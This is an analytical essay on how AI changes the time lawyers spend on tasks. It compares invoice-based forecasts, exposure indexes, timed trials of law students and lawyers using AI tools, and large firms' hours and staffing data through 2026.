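Offices earned an average of $227,000 per lawyer. Garicano and Hubbard estimated that the offices would have earned at most $175,000 per lawyer if every lawyer had handled a representative share of the work alone, so delegation raised output by at least 30%. The median gain was 26%, and a tenth of lawyers worked in offices where the gain was 58% or more.

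These figures come from revenue and pay, not time records. Garicano and Hubbard assume that a partner hires associates until the next one would cost as much as he or she brings in, and they estimate the gain from delegation on that basis. If some of that revenue came from unnecessary junior hours, the 30% overstates how much useful work delegation added. The offices were also very different from today's large firms. The average partner had 0.6 associates, and about 70% of lawyers were either associates or partners in offices without associates. The study supports the idea that delegation can be very productive, but it does not show whether a firm with several associates per partner delegates too much.

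### Invoices sorted by task

The best-known data on how lawyers at large firms divide their time come from *Can Robots Be Lawyers?* (2017), by the law professor Dana Remus and the economist Frank Levy. They wanted to test predictions that software would soon replace large numbers of lawyers. They thought these predictions were speculative because nobody had shown how much time lawyers spent on the tasks software could do.

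Remus and Levy used anonymized invoices from Sky Analytics, a company that helps corporate clients check their legal bills. The invoices ran from 2012 to early 2015 and covered $2.31 billion of billing in 2014 alone. Most entries carried one of the 114 task codes of the Uniform Task-Based Management System, which Remus and Levy merged into 13 tasks. Sky Analytics added each lawyer's rank and years of practice. In firms with more than 1,000 lawyers, associates in their first two years billed 18% of the hours, other associates 50% and partners 32%.

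The table shows how each group at these firms divided its billed time, leaving out the four smallest tasks apart from legal research.

| Task | All | Partners | Senior associates | Junior associates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal analysis and strategy | 28.5% | 31.1% | 28.7% | 23.5% |
| Court appearances and preparation | 13.9% | 13.8% | 14.7% | 12.0% |
| Legal writing | 11.4% | 9.5% | 12.5% | 10.1% |
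| Advising clients | 9.3% | 14.8% | 6.2% | 8.3% |
| Fact investigation | 9.2% | 6.7% | 9.2% | 13.9% |
| Other communications | 8.8% | 5.1% | 11.1% | 9.0% |
| Document drafting | 5.0% | 4.8% | 5.4% | 4.4% |
| Document review | 4.1% | 1.1% | 4.5% | 8.5% |
| Case administration | 3.7% | 6.0% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Legal research | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% |

Remus and Levy pointed out that even the most junior associates billed only 8.5% of their time to document review, although newspapers had described software replacing large numbers of junior lawyers who did this work. Software was probably not the reason for the low share, because courts and firms did not begin to accept it for this purpose until 2012, and document review made up just 6% of all lawyers' billed time in that year's invoices. More likely, clients had already moved the work to cheaper lawyers elsewhere.

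They also used the table to check whether firms give juniors the tasks that are easiest to automate. They reasoned that a profit-maximizing firm assigns each task to the cheapest lawyer who can do it acceptably, so the rank of the lawyers doing a task should indicate how hard lawyers find it. They found no strong link between rank and ease of automation. Juniors do most of the document review, which is easy to automate, but they also do most of the fact investigation, which involves interviewing people and was then very hard to automate.

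The argument about rank is weaker under hourly billing. As the memo example shows, a firm can profit by giving a task to an associate who is not the cheapest choice for the client. Juniors may spend 14% of their time on fact investigation because they do it cheaply, or because clients seldom object. The invoices record who did the work but not how long another lawyer would have taken, so we can't use them to identify overstaffing.

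### How the forecast reached 13%

Remus and Levy spent 18 months interviewing computer scientists, software developers and lawyers about what the technology of the time could do. They then sorted the tasks into three groups by how much labour software would save, calling these "eyeball" classifications. They judged each task by whether it had enough structure for a computer to follow rules or learn a pattern from examples.

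Software could easily do document review. Lawyers sort a sample of perhaps one or two thousand documents, and the software uses it to estimate how likely each remaining document is to be relevant. Software could do only part of the review of a company's contracts before a merger, because it could find standard clauses but could miss a problem nobody had thought to look for. Remus and Levy thought computers could not yet do legal writing, because one precedent can support either side of a case and computers could not yet determine how to use it.

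They assumed that software would cut the time spent on document review by 85%, on the middle group of tasks by 19% and on the rest by 5%. Applying these cuts to the shares of billed hours reproduces their forecast.

| Tasks | Share of billed hours | Assumed cut | Share of all hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | 4.1% | 85% | 3.5% |
| Legal analysis and strategy | 28.5% | 19% | 5.4% |
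| Research, drafting, merger reviews and case administration | 11.2% | 19% | 2.1% |
| Everything else | 56.0% | 5% | 2.8% |
| Total | 99.8% | | 13.8% |

Remus and Levy estimate that software could reduce lawyers' hours by 13% in total. Since law firms adopt technology slowly, they spread the reduction over five years, or 2.5% a year. They did not consider this trivial, because output per hour in the wider US economy was growing by less than 1.5% a year. But they concluded that software was only one reason for the weak market for lawyers. Large firms had laid off 8.7% of their associates in 2009, before most of this software was in use.

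Applying the same cuts to each rank separately would reduce junior associates' hours by about 17%, senior associates' by 14% and partners' by 12%. Nearly all the difference between ranks comes from document review, so the forecast gives little support to the idea that software would mainly replace juniors.

### Where the cuts came from

None of the three percentages comes from measuring lawyers. The 85% is a guess that Remus and Levy set high to avoid understating the effect.

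The 19% comes from a bank department that dealt with problem checks, such as those written on closed accounts or accounts without enough money. Clerks used to search through boxes for the paper checks. When the bank switched to digital images and reorganized the department, it needed 470 people instead of 650 for the same volume of work, a cut of 28%. Remus and Levy attributed two thirds of that cut, or 19% of the original staff, to the images and the rest to the reorganization.

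The 5% comes from a three-year study of electronic medical records in 42 medical practices. Practices whose use of the records was one standard deviation higher got 5% more output per clinician, largely because doctors could see more patients by passing some services to physician assistants. That saves doctors' time, but some of the work has only moved to other people. The study also measured output in the units that practices bill for, so the benchmark for the most human parts of a lawyer's job has the same weakness as the invoices.

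Legal analysis and strategy contributes the most to the forecast, at 5.4%. That figure combines the bank's 19% with the vaguest task code on the list, which can cover anything from planning a trial to rereading the file. The forecast depends heavily on that figure being right.

Remus and Levy also assumed that the amount and quality of legal work would stay the same. Large firms' billing had barely grown since 2010, which gave the assumption some support, but they doubted it would hold in the long run. They gave the example of cash machines, which reduced the number of tellers each bank branch needed. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and for a time there were more tellers relative to the population than before.

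The forecast is now mainly of historical interest because language models can do more than it assumed. They can draft briefs and memos, which Remus and Levy put in the 5% group. If AI halved the time spent on legal writing alone, the estimated cut in total hours would rise from 13.8% to 19%. If it also halved the time spent on legal analysis and strategy, the cut would be 28%. These figures are illustrations. Experiments that time lawyers with and without AI are a better source for the cuts to each task than data from banks or medical practices. The estimates of how lawyers' hours are divided among tasks are harder to replace, because few researchers have had access to so many invoices.

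### Research that clients won't pay for

According to the invoices, legal research took 0.5% of lawyers' time at the largest firms. A junior associate who billed 1,900 hours a year would have spent about 30 of them on research, which few people who have worked with junior associates would believe.

Jean O'Grady, who directed research services at a large firm, told Remus and Levy that clients dislike seeing a lot of research on a bill, so partners may move the time to the task it supported, to legal analysis and strategy, or off the bill altogether. Consistent with this, partners told the Thomson Reuters Institute that online research was among their most common reasons for cutting other lawyers' time. Block billing probably makes the records less accurate too, because an entry covering several tasks usually gets only one code.

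How much this distorts the forecast depends on where the hours went. Research time moved to analysis and strategy makes no difference, because Remus and Levy cut that category and research by the same 19%. Time moved to legal writing makes the forecast slightly too low. If five points of the 11.4% for writing were really research, the forecast would rise by 0.7 points. Hours that were worked but taken off the bill are missing from the data. Remus and Levy acknowledge that the shares are distorted because firms don't bill all of their juniors' time.

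The distortion matters more now that AI may speed up research much more than strategy. Suppose research really takes 10% of lawyers' time and AI halves it. That saves 5% of all hours, but a forecast based on invoices, which put research at 0.5% of hours, would show a saving of only 0.25%. Forecasts that reuse these shares should treat research, analysis and writing as one block of about 40% of billed hours, because the split between them partly reflects what clients are willing to pay for.

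More basically, the forecast assumes that billed hours equal the labour that cases need. It therefore counts hours the client did not need as necessary work. How this affects the result depends on which tasks contain those hours.

### The reviewers missing from the data

The invoices cover law firms that work for corporations. They leave out lawyers who practise alone, about 40% of the profession, but this matters little for large-firm litigation. The omission of contract lawyers, whether hired by the firm or the client, is much more important because they did some of the document work. According to Remus and Levy's interviews, by 2004 firms and clients could hire many contract lawyers to sort documents at much lower rates than associates.

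RAND's *Where the Money Goes* (2012) uses cost data on 57 cases from eight very large companies. In a typical case, document review accounted for 73% of the cost of producing electronic evidence, processing the files for 19%, and collecting them for 8%. Outside law firms received about 70% of the money and were the main recipients of review spending in 45 of the 49 cases with data. The companies volunteered and picked the cases themselves, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

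Document review takes only 4.1% of large firms' hours in Remus and Levy's invoices, which include mergers and other work with no discovery. RAND's 73% is a share of the cost of producing evidence, not of the whole legal bill. RAND also studied companies as they were starting to move the first reading of documents from their main law firm to vendors and specialized firms, while Remus and Levy's invoices date from after that change.

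A law firm's invoices could leave out the hours contract lawyers spend reviewing documents, and a rough calculation shows how much this could matter. RAND treats 100 documents an hour as about the fastest a person can review, and 50 as a common pace. In the faulty-parts lawsuit, the supplier had half a million emails, which would take 5,000 to 10,000 hours to read at those rates, though software would first remove duplicates. Suppose contract lawyers spend 5,000 hours reviewing the emails and the supplier's law firm bills another 5,000 hours. Remus and Levy's cuts would save 690 of the firm's hours, or 13.8%. Cutting the contract lawyers' time by 85% would save another 4,250, bringing the total saving to 49% of all hours on the case.

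Remus and Levy considered this objection and thought it was weak. People in charge of discovery told them that software had replaced contract lawyers on some of the work, but the volume of documents had grown enough to keep employment steady. That may well have been true in 2016, but their interviews are the only evidence they offer.

In one earlier study that RAND reviewed, seven teams of lawyers with the same training and instructions judged the same 28,000 documents, and the share they marked as relevant ranged from 23% to 54%. RAND attributes most such disagreement to reviewers' mistakes, not to unclear documents. Somebody had to do the review, so the hours were needed, but software did not have to be very accurate to match the lawyers' accuracy. One test suggested that software would have saved about 80% of lawyers' review time, not counting the vendor's own work. That is close to the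 85% that Remus and Levy assumed. None of the eight companies used such software for review at the time, and RAND thought that outside law firms might resist it.

### Forecasts that avoid billing records

Most later forecasts don't use invoices. In the best known, *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (March 2023), Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could automate 44% of work tasks in legal occupations, compared with 25% across the US economy. Only office and administrative support had a higher share, at 46%.

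They started from O*NET, a US government database that describes what people do in more than 900 occupations and rates how important and difficult each activity is. They judged that AI could do 13 of its 39 general work activities, including processing information and checking compliance with standards, up to level 4 on a seven-point difficulty scale. Evaluating a complicated insurance claim is level 4, but they assumed AI could not rule on a complicated motion in court, which is level 6. The 44% is the share of legal work, weighted by importance and complexity, that fell within these limits.

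Partners who hide research under another code and lawyers who pad bills distort invoices but do not affect this method. It also covers paralegals and other staff in legal occupations.

But an activity can be essential to a lawyer's job and take only ten minutes a day. Suppose three activities are equally important and take 60%, 30% and 10% of the week. If AI could do only one of them, this method would put the exposed share at a third, whether the possible saving was 60% of the week or 10%. Hatzius and colleagues had no data on hours, so they could not tell whether the 44% was too high or too low.

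The 44% figure is not specific to large firms and does not show how the savings would divide between partners and associates. It also allows no time for checking the AI's output. For illustration, the paper assumed that AI would probably replace jobs in which it could do at least half of the work, and would mostly assist people in jobs where it could do 10% to 49%. The legal average falls in the second group, though some legal occupations were above that range. People often misread the 44% as the share of legal jobs that will disappear.

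It is also dated, since Hatzius and colleagues were writing days after the release of GPT-4. Their estimate for the whole economy ranged from 14% to 27%, depending on how difficult a task they assumed AI could manage, and rose to 35% if robots could also do physical work. The limit at level 4 would be hard to defend for the models of late 2026.

### The newest estimates for lawyers

The most recent estimate specific to lawyers is from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency. Its 2025 index gives lawyers an average task exposure of 36%, up three points from 2023, according to Singulariki, a private website that compiles such data. That puts lawyers above about two thirds of the 427 occupations listed. Exposure means how far AI can attempt a task, not how much of lawyers' time it could save. The 36% is also not comparable with Goldman Sachs's 44%, which measured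 something else for a broader group.

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) in August 2026, combines five earlier studies to rank 831 occupations and sorts them into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. Two of the studies assess whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. Two others use records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do. The categories only compare occupations with each other, so they can't be converted into hours. BLS warns that they do not forecast job losses, and that the three studies of what AI could do in theory assume technology no later than mid-2023.

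Forecasts of jobs are much less dramatic than estimates of exposure to AI. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) discusses how to allow for AI in job forecasts. In the accompanying projections, BLS expected AI to reduce the time that lawyers and paralegals spend on document review, but still expected the number of lawyers to grow by 5.2% and the number of paralegals by 1.2% by 2033. Its newer projections have legal occupations growing about as fast as the average occupation from 2025 to 2035. However, BLS's *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* lists legal secretaries among the occupations it expects to shrink.

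Remus and Levy's 13% and BLS's 5.2% growth do not directly contradict each other, because Remus and Levy estimated how many hours the same work would take with new software, while BLS also allows for growth in the amount of work. If software saves 2.5% of lawyers' time each year, the amount of legal work has to grow by slightly more than 2.5% a year for employment to rise.

Legal services employment has been rising so far, reaching 1.2452 million jobs in July 2026, 1.8% more than a year earlier, according to the legal website FindLaw. The count includes secretaries and paralegals as well as lawyers, at firms of every size, so jobs at large firms or for juniors could have fallen even as the total rose. FindLaw also reports that fewer of the 2025 law graduates found jobs at firms with more than 500 lawyers. Large firms usually recruit well before graduation, so those hiring decisions may have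 depended more on what partners expected in 2023 and 2024 than on the time AI was saving them by 2025.

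## Experiments that time lawyers with and without AI

Remus and Levy took most of their estimates of how much time lawyers could save from a bank and from medical practices. Since 2023, researchers have measured such savings directly by timing people on the same legal task with and without a language model. Most of the participants were law students, and most of the savings fell between 12% and 37%. How many hours those percentages would save a law firm depends on how long the work took before AI, and experiments measure that time very differently from bills.

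### The first trial, with GPT-4

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz ran the first randomized trial of AI help with legal analysis, reported in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In the summer of 2023, 59 students at the University of Minnesota did four tasks typical of a junior associate's work. They drafted a complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit), a contract between a homeowner and a house painter, a section of an employee handbook, and a memo advising a client about a product warning. After about two hours of training videos, each student did two tasks with GPT-4, then the strongest general model on the market, and two without it. The professors graded the work without knowing who had used GPT-4.

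| Task | Minutes without GPT-4 | Minutes with GPT-4 | Time saved | Change in grade (out of 4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 161 | 122 | 24% | +0.17 |
| Contract | 70 | 48 | 32% | +0.24 |
| Employee handbook | 37 | 29 | 21% | +0.07 |
| Client memo | 244 | 216 | 12% | −0.07 |

All four time savings were statistically significant, but the change in grade was significant only for the contract. Together, the four tasks took 8.5 hours without GPT-4 and 6.9 hours with it, a saving of 19%. That is less than the average of the four percentages because the memo took nearly half the time and had the smallest percentage saving. The memo was also the task closest to litigation analysis, since students had to read four court decisions and apply them to the client's problem. Because there were so few students, the true saving on the memo could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 22%.

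GPT-4 saved slow and fast students about the same amount of time, but where it improved grades, the weakest students gained most. Choi and colleagues considered their time savings a lower bound because models would improve, lawyers would get specialized tools, and people would become more skilled with months of practice. Models have clearly improved since then, with OpenAI moving from GPT-4 to GPT-6, but it is less clear how this has affected the time saved.

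### Better models, similar savings

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer kinds of tool on 127 law students at Minnesota and Michigan in late 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. vLex's Vincent AI looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them. Each student did two tasks with o1-preview, two with Vincent AI and two with neither, according to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025). Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the study, and OpenAI and vLex gave free access to their tools.

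Students finished five of the six tasks faster, by 14% to 37% with Vincent AI and by 12% to 28% with o1-preview, according to LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025). Unlike GPT-4, both tools also clearly improved the quality of the work, raising it on four tasks by 8% to 15% with Vincent AI and by roughly 10% to 28% with o1-preview. The gains were mostly in litigation work, such as analysing a complaint, and neither tool improved the drafting of a non-disclosure agreement.

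Accounts of this trial often quote its productivity gains, which do not convert into hours saved. The gains reached 140% in the working paper and range from 50% to 130% in the published version, and AI World (2026) concluded from them that the productivity question was "empirically settled". A student who saves 28% of the time finishes 39% more tasks an hour, and if each task is also 28% better, output per hour rises by 78%. Gains above 100% must come from another way of averaging, perhaps one in which a few very fast students raise the average a lot. If a 140% gain came entirely from speed, it would mean 58% fewer hours, about double the largest time saving that the trial found with o1-preview.

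Two further trials suggest that the kind of help AI gives matters as much as which model is used. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, had 206 law students read and assess legal complaints. When AI highlighted passages in the text, the students took 30% less time with no loss of quality. When it gave them a one-sentence summary instead, they were no faster, probably because they still had to read the complaint. Two of the four researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software.

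In a 2026 trial at Minnesota, about 100 students had up to 75 minutes to combine five sources into a memo explaining a legal rule. Students using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished sooner and wrote memos that were 50% to 70% better than those written without AI, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. Later, every student had 20 minutes to revise a different memo with AI. Weak drafts often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the study, notes that Google had released Gemini 3 by the time the results appeared in April 2026. Google has since released Gemini 4.

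Between 2023 and 2026, the gains in quality from AI grew from almost nothing to very large, while the measured time savings stayed in roughly the same range. The comparison is loose because the tasks differed. One explanation is that the students still did the reading, judging and editing themselves. If those steps take 70% of the time on a memo, a model that drafts instantly can save at most 30%. The students also decided when to stop, so they may have spent some of the time they saved improving their work beyond the quality they reached without AI.

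### A trial set in a courthouse

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower task, reviewing requests for default judgments. A default judgment is a ruling against a defendant who never responded to the lawsuit. Before granting one in a debt case, the Los Angeles court must check that the creditor's papers meet over a dozen requirements. The researchers built a tool on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that recommends an answer on each of seven main requirements and shows the passages it relied on.

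After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases. Half of the students used an AI tool, and they took 25.9% less time and were 6% more accurate than the rest. They saved the most time on requirements that meant searching many pages for one fact, such as the date of the last payment (34%). They saved 7% when checking whether the file proved that the defendant had agreed to the debt, which takes one look at one document, and that difference was not statistically significant.

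The published averages imply that a student needed about 5.8 minutes for the seven requirements without the tool and 4.3 minutes with it. The researchers estimate from the court's staffing and caseload that its own lawyers spend about four minutes on a case. The students saved about a quarter of their time with the tool but were still slightly slower than the court was without AI. The court is fast partly because it misses things. It had rejected none of the requests in the researchers' random sample, although six had defects that should have stopped the judgment. Research assistants who checked the same kind of file carefully took 14 minutes. The court might well make better decisions in the same number of hours if it adopted the tool.

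### Trials with practising lawyers

The largest trial with practising lawyers involved 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms. The economist David Autor and six Google researchers gave some of them a custom AI drafting tool for three months. Independent lawyers scored the drafts without knowing who had used AI, according to *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026). Access to the tool raised quality by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. A gain of 0.38 would move an average lawyer to about the 65th percentile of those without AI.

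The trial by Autor and his colleagues was mainly designed to measure quality and skill, so it provides little evidence about time saved. It does test Choi and colleagues' idea that gains grow with practice, and nearly all of the improvement had appeared after ten days. The trial also has weaknesses common in field studies: Google paid for it, the firms already drafted patents for Google, and only 91 lawyers finished. Lawyers who found the tool useless or were too busy may have been the most likely to drop out.

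Using AI did not teach junior lawyers to review a patent application without it. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that juniors who had used the tool produced more strong results and more weak ones, while senior lawyers who had used it showed better judgment than those who had not. Firms rely on experienced people to check work by juniors and software, so it matters whether juniors still learn to do it. The study lasted three months, which is too short to tell whether they will.

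Other studies of working lawyers are small or rely on the lawyers' own reports. Worledge and colleagues cite a test in which four software lawyers saved a lot of time checking licences. Chien and Kim gave AI tools to 91 legal aid lawyers, who reported their own results. None of these studies timed litigators at a large firm.

### Comparing finished work

Newer AI agents can carry out a whole task, from reading the documents to writing the advice, so it makes sense to compare their finished work with a lawyer's. Vals, a company that tests AI models, made an early comparison in February 2025. Legal Tech Monitor's *Legal AI tools show promise in first of its kind benchmark study* (2025) reports that the products Harvey and CoCounsel did best. OpenAI's GDPval, also from 2025, covers 44 occupations, including lawyers. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, and other professionals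 then chose between a model's answer and a human's without knowing which was which. The score measures how often reviewers like the model's work at least as much as the human's, not how many hours the model would save.

In contract drafting, lawyers took nearly 13 minutes a task and AI tools took seconds, according to LawNext's *AI tools match or exceed human lawyers in contract drafting benchmark study* (2025). But a lawyer has to read the draft before a client can use it, which would reduce the time saved from almost 100% to 62% if checking takes five minutes, or 23% if it takes ten. The lawyers surveyed for the study also seem to see checking as a problem. When asked what would make them use AI more, 35% put easier checking first and 21% put greater accuracy first.

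The benchmark closest to large-firm litigation is CoCoBench, which Thomson Reuters (2026) published in August. In one task, a client has just received an antitrust complaint, and the agent must pick out the important facts, assess the claims and identify possible defences. The company wants to know whether an experienced lawyer could use the result, since an answer can cite a real case that does not support the point. It sells CoCounsel, an AI assistant for lawyers, so it has an interest in the outcome. To estimate time savings from these scores, someone would have to time a litigation team on the same complaint and measure how long a lawyer takes to check the agent's work before being willing to sign it.

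### Where the human time comes from

Researchers calculate the time AI saves as a fraction of the time people take without it. They can get that baseline by timing people in an experiment, asking an expert how long the task takes, or reading the hours from a bill.

Suppose a client paid for 10 hours of work on a research memo that needed only 7.5. One associate repeated a colleague's search, another sat in on a call in which she had no role, and both rounded up their time entries. With AI, the same lawyers could do the needed work to the same standard in 5.25 hours.

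| Human time comes from | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clocked in an experiment | 7.5 | 5.25 | 30% |
| Expert's estimate | 9 | 5.25 | 42% |
| Bill | 10 | 5.25 | 47.5% |

The lawyers do the same work with AI in every row. Measured against the bill, the saving is 4.75 hours, but AI accounts for only 2.25 of them. The client could have saved the other 2.5 without AI by refusing to pay for them. The expert's 9 hours is an invented figure, but someone recalling similar memos could plausibly include some of the waste and forget the rest.

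A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake by applying an experiment's 30% time saving to all 10 billed hours. That predicts a bill of 7 hours, which is right only if the unnecessary and unworked hours also fall by 30%. If the firm still bills all 2.5 of those hours, the bill falls to 7.75 hours, and if it bills none of them, to 5.25. The experiment cannot show which will happen, and the difference affects estimates of jobs as well as bills.

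Bills can also understate the hours worked. If the partner had written off 3 hours because the associates were still learning, the bill would have shown 7 hours, and the saving would have looked like 25%.

The studies differ in which of these baselines they use.

| Study | Human time |
|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Clocked by the students, who recorded their own time |
| Schwarcz and colleagues, Nielsen and colleagues | Clocked during the experiment |
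| Worledge and colleagues | Clocked by a website, alongside a court average estimated from staffing |
| GDPval | Estimated by the professionals who wrote the tasks |
| Remus and Levy | Read from bills |

Some studies estimate the time lawyers would take with AI instead of measuring it. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) describes software that grades AI answers to legal questions so that lawyers need to check fewer of them. It projects that the shorter review would save 30% of their review time. People who quote such savings rarely say whether they were measured or projected.

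### Why trials can mislead in both directions

Students in a trial gain nothing by taking longer. Choi and colleagues paid each student a flat $300, partly to discourage slow work. They told students to imagine a client who wanted to keep fees down, and to stop once they would be comfortable handing the work to a supervisor. An associate who is 60 hours short of a bonus in November has a reason to take longer. Each student also worked alone, so nobody duplicated a colleague's research or sat silent in a meeting. The trials therefore measure something close to the hours a task needs, with little of the unnecessary work that surveys and court reviews have found at firms. If AI leads a firm to drop that work as well, its hours will fall by more than the trials suggest.

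The students' times are an imperfect measure of the hours the work needs, because students are beginners. Someone who has written 20 memos on product warnings would not need four hours for another, and might save fewer minutes with AI. Students also had at most five hours for the client memo and took 4.1 on average without GPT-4. The limit probably stopped some of the slowest, which would make the measured saving too small.

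Participants in the trials also worked on well-defined tasks. The students who drafted the complaint received the facts and the legal elements of each claim, whereas a litigator has to get the facts from a client who may have forgotten some and be reluctant to share others. In the invoices Remus and Levy studied, court appearances, advising clients and other communications took 32% of lawyers' billed time at the largest firms. None of the trials covers that work. If AI saves 30% of the time spent on everything else but no time on that work, the total saving is about 20%.

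Coordination will probably be the slowest part of lawyers' work to change. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes a field experiment at 66 large firms in many industries, which gave randomly chosen workers Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into their email, documents and meetings. The workers who used it spent three fewer hours a week on email, a cut of 25%, but no less time in meetings, according to Marginal Revolution's *AI and time allocation* (2025). Workers can answer email faster on their own, but they have to agree with each other to shorten a meeting. A litigation team that still holds a weekly call with six lawyers will bill for that call even if AI helps each of them draft faster.

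Students also don't bear a lawyer's responsibility for mistakes. In the trial of o1-preview and Vincent AI, the students' work contained 11 hallucinations, such as invented cases, in about 250 assignments done with o1-preview, and three in about 250 done with Vincent AI. A student loses a few marks for citing an invented case, but a lawyer who files one can face sanctions. Nobody knows in advance which brief contains one, so someone has to check every citation. Newer models may make fewer such errors, but the check will take just as long until lawyers trust the tool enough to skip it. GPT-4 saved 29 minutes on the client memo in the first trial, and half an hour of extra checking would have used up the whole saving.

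## Hours, bills and staffing in firms that have adopted AI

Large US law firms have spent heavily on AI since 2023. By mid-2026 their lawyers were working more hours in total than a year earlier and charging about 7% more per hour, and the firms were still hiring. AI may still have saved them a lot of time, because a lawyer who finishes a brief sooner can take on another case or do more on the same one, which keeps the firm's total hours from falling.

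### From sixteen hours to four minutes

Robert Couture, a former executive director of the large firm McGuireWoods, interviewed chief operating officers and partners in charge of AI at ten firms in the Am Law 100, the hundred US firms with the highest revenue. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Law Firms’ Business Models*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, reports the results. In one example from high-volume litigation, in which a client faces many similar lawsuits, a system for responding to complaints had cut an associate's time from 16 hours to three or four minutes.

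Couture does not explain how he chose the ten firms, and he offered them anonymity, so nobody outside can check the figure. Firms that are pleased with their AI projects are probably more willing to discuss them, and the people he interviewed were often responsible for those projects. He also reports that firms tested and dropped many ideas that did not work as hoped. The complaint system is therefore the best result from an unknown number of attempts, in the most repetitive kind of litigation. If responding to complaints took up 2% of a firm's hours, eliminating the task would save less than a year's growth in the hours that large firms work.

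It is also unclear what the 16 hours represent. Responses to similar complaints should look much alike, so an associate with a good template would not need two days to write one. The figure could be a typical time from the firm's records or somebody's memory of a bad case. Three or four minutes leaves no time to check the draft against the client's facts. If the associate spent two hours on that check, the saving would still be about 87%.

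All the interviewees expected lawyers to become much more productive, but none expected to need fewer of them. Most thought total hours would stay about the same or grow, because lawyers would spend the time they saved on analysis and strategy. One said their firm had just hired its largest-ever class of associates. In litigation, this plan resembles the contest model, in which both sides do more work when it becomes cheaper.

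The interviewees could have admitted to planned job cuts without being identified, so their agreement carries some weight. But Couture cites an October 2024 survey as support, which suggests he did the interviews around then or soon after, when AI models were much weaker. He also reported that clients were comfortable with hourly billing and expected faster, better service more than lower bills, but some of the largest clients have since changed their minds.

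### Total hours and headcount

Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to law firms, also collects their financial data. In its *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026), based on 184 firms, "demand" means the billable hours that lawyers worked, before partners or clients cut any. "Productivity" means hours worked per lawyer (Chan, *Q1 2026 LFFI analysis*, 2026), so lawyers who used AI to do the same work in less time would lower their measured productivity.

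The table shows changes from the same quarter a year earlier, beginning with Thomson Reuters' *Q2 2025 Law Firm Financial Index* (2025). The last column is calculated from the first two, because total hours can grow faster than hours per lawyer only if the number of lawyers grows.

| Quarter | Total hours | Hours per lawyer | Hourly rates | Implied number of lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | +1.6% | −1.3% | +7.4% | +2.9% |
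| Q3 2025 | +3.9% | +0.4% | +7.4% | +3.5% |
| Q4 2025 | +3.3% | +0.4% | +7.1% | +2.9% |
| Q1 2026 | +2.7% | −0.4% | +7.0% | +3.1% |

Growth in hours peaked in Thomson Reuters' *Q3 2025 Law Firm Financial Index* (2025), when tariffs and new regulation were sending companies to their lawyers. It slowed a little in Thomson Reuters' *2025 Q4 Law Firm Financial Index* (2026) and again in its *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026* (2026), but stayed well above the long-run average of less than 1% a year. Litigation hours rose 2.5% in 2025 and 2.9% in the first quarter of 2026. Thomson Reuters' *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026) reported that 2026 was on course to be the strongest year for hours since 2021. In the second quarter, hours per lawyer rose at the 200 largest firms and fell at midsize ones.

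These figures give only total hours, which equal the number of cases multiplied by the hours per case. If AI had cut the hours needed for a typical case by 10% while firms took on 14% more cases, total hours would still have grown by about 3%. That would be a large increase in cases for one year, but not for two or three. Thomson Reuters does not publish a count of cases that could be used to check this.

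A small effect of AI would also be hard to see among the ordinary changes in hours. In January 2026 Thomson Reuters expected hours to be shrinking by the middle of the year, mainly because companies planned to spend less on lawyers, but hours kept growing. Forecasts can be wrong about whether hours will rise or fall, so nobody can detect an AI effect of one or two percentage points from total hours alone.

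Similarly, the 184 firms employed 2.9% more lawyers in 2025, and US employment in legal services as a whole has also been rising. Thomson Reuters concluded in May that AI in the industry had so far been "additive rather than substitutive", meaning that firms were paying for both more technology and more people. *Q2 2026 LFFI analysis* (Arvizu, 2026) put the growth in spending on technology and knowledge management at 11.6%.

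The largest firms have been more cautious about hiring. Since January 2023 the average Am Law 100 firm has increased its headcount by about 5%, compared with more than 8% at smaller firms in the data, and in early 2026 the largest firms cut their spending on recruitment. Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* cites a 2025 report that firms had slowed associate hiring or shrunk their summer programs, the paid internships through which they recruit. AI may be a reason, but a simpler possible explanation is that the Am Law 100's total hours fell for much of 2025 because clients were moving work to firms that in many cases charged 40% less.

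### Associates are doing more of the work

Junior lawyers' share of the hours has risen, though it should be falling if AI were replacing them. In the second quarter of 2026, hours grew 4.3% for associates and 6.0% for non-equity partners, who hold the title but do not share fully in the profits, and fell 1.2% for equity partners, who own the firm. Miranda (2026) calculates in *Q2 2026 LFFI analysis* that associates worked 1.55 hours for each hour an equity partner worked in late 2025, above the previous peak of 1.44 during the 2008 crisis. The ratio was 1.47 in the first half of 2026, though it usually dips early in the year.

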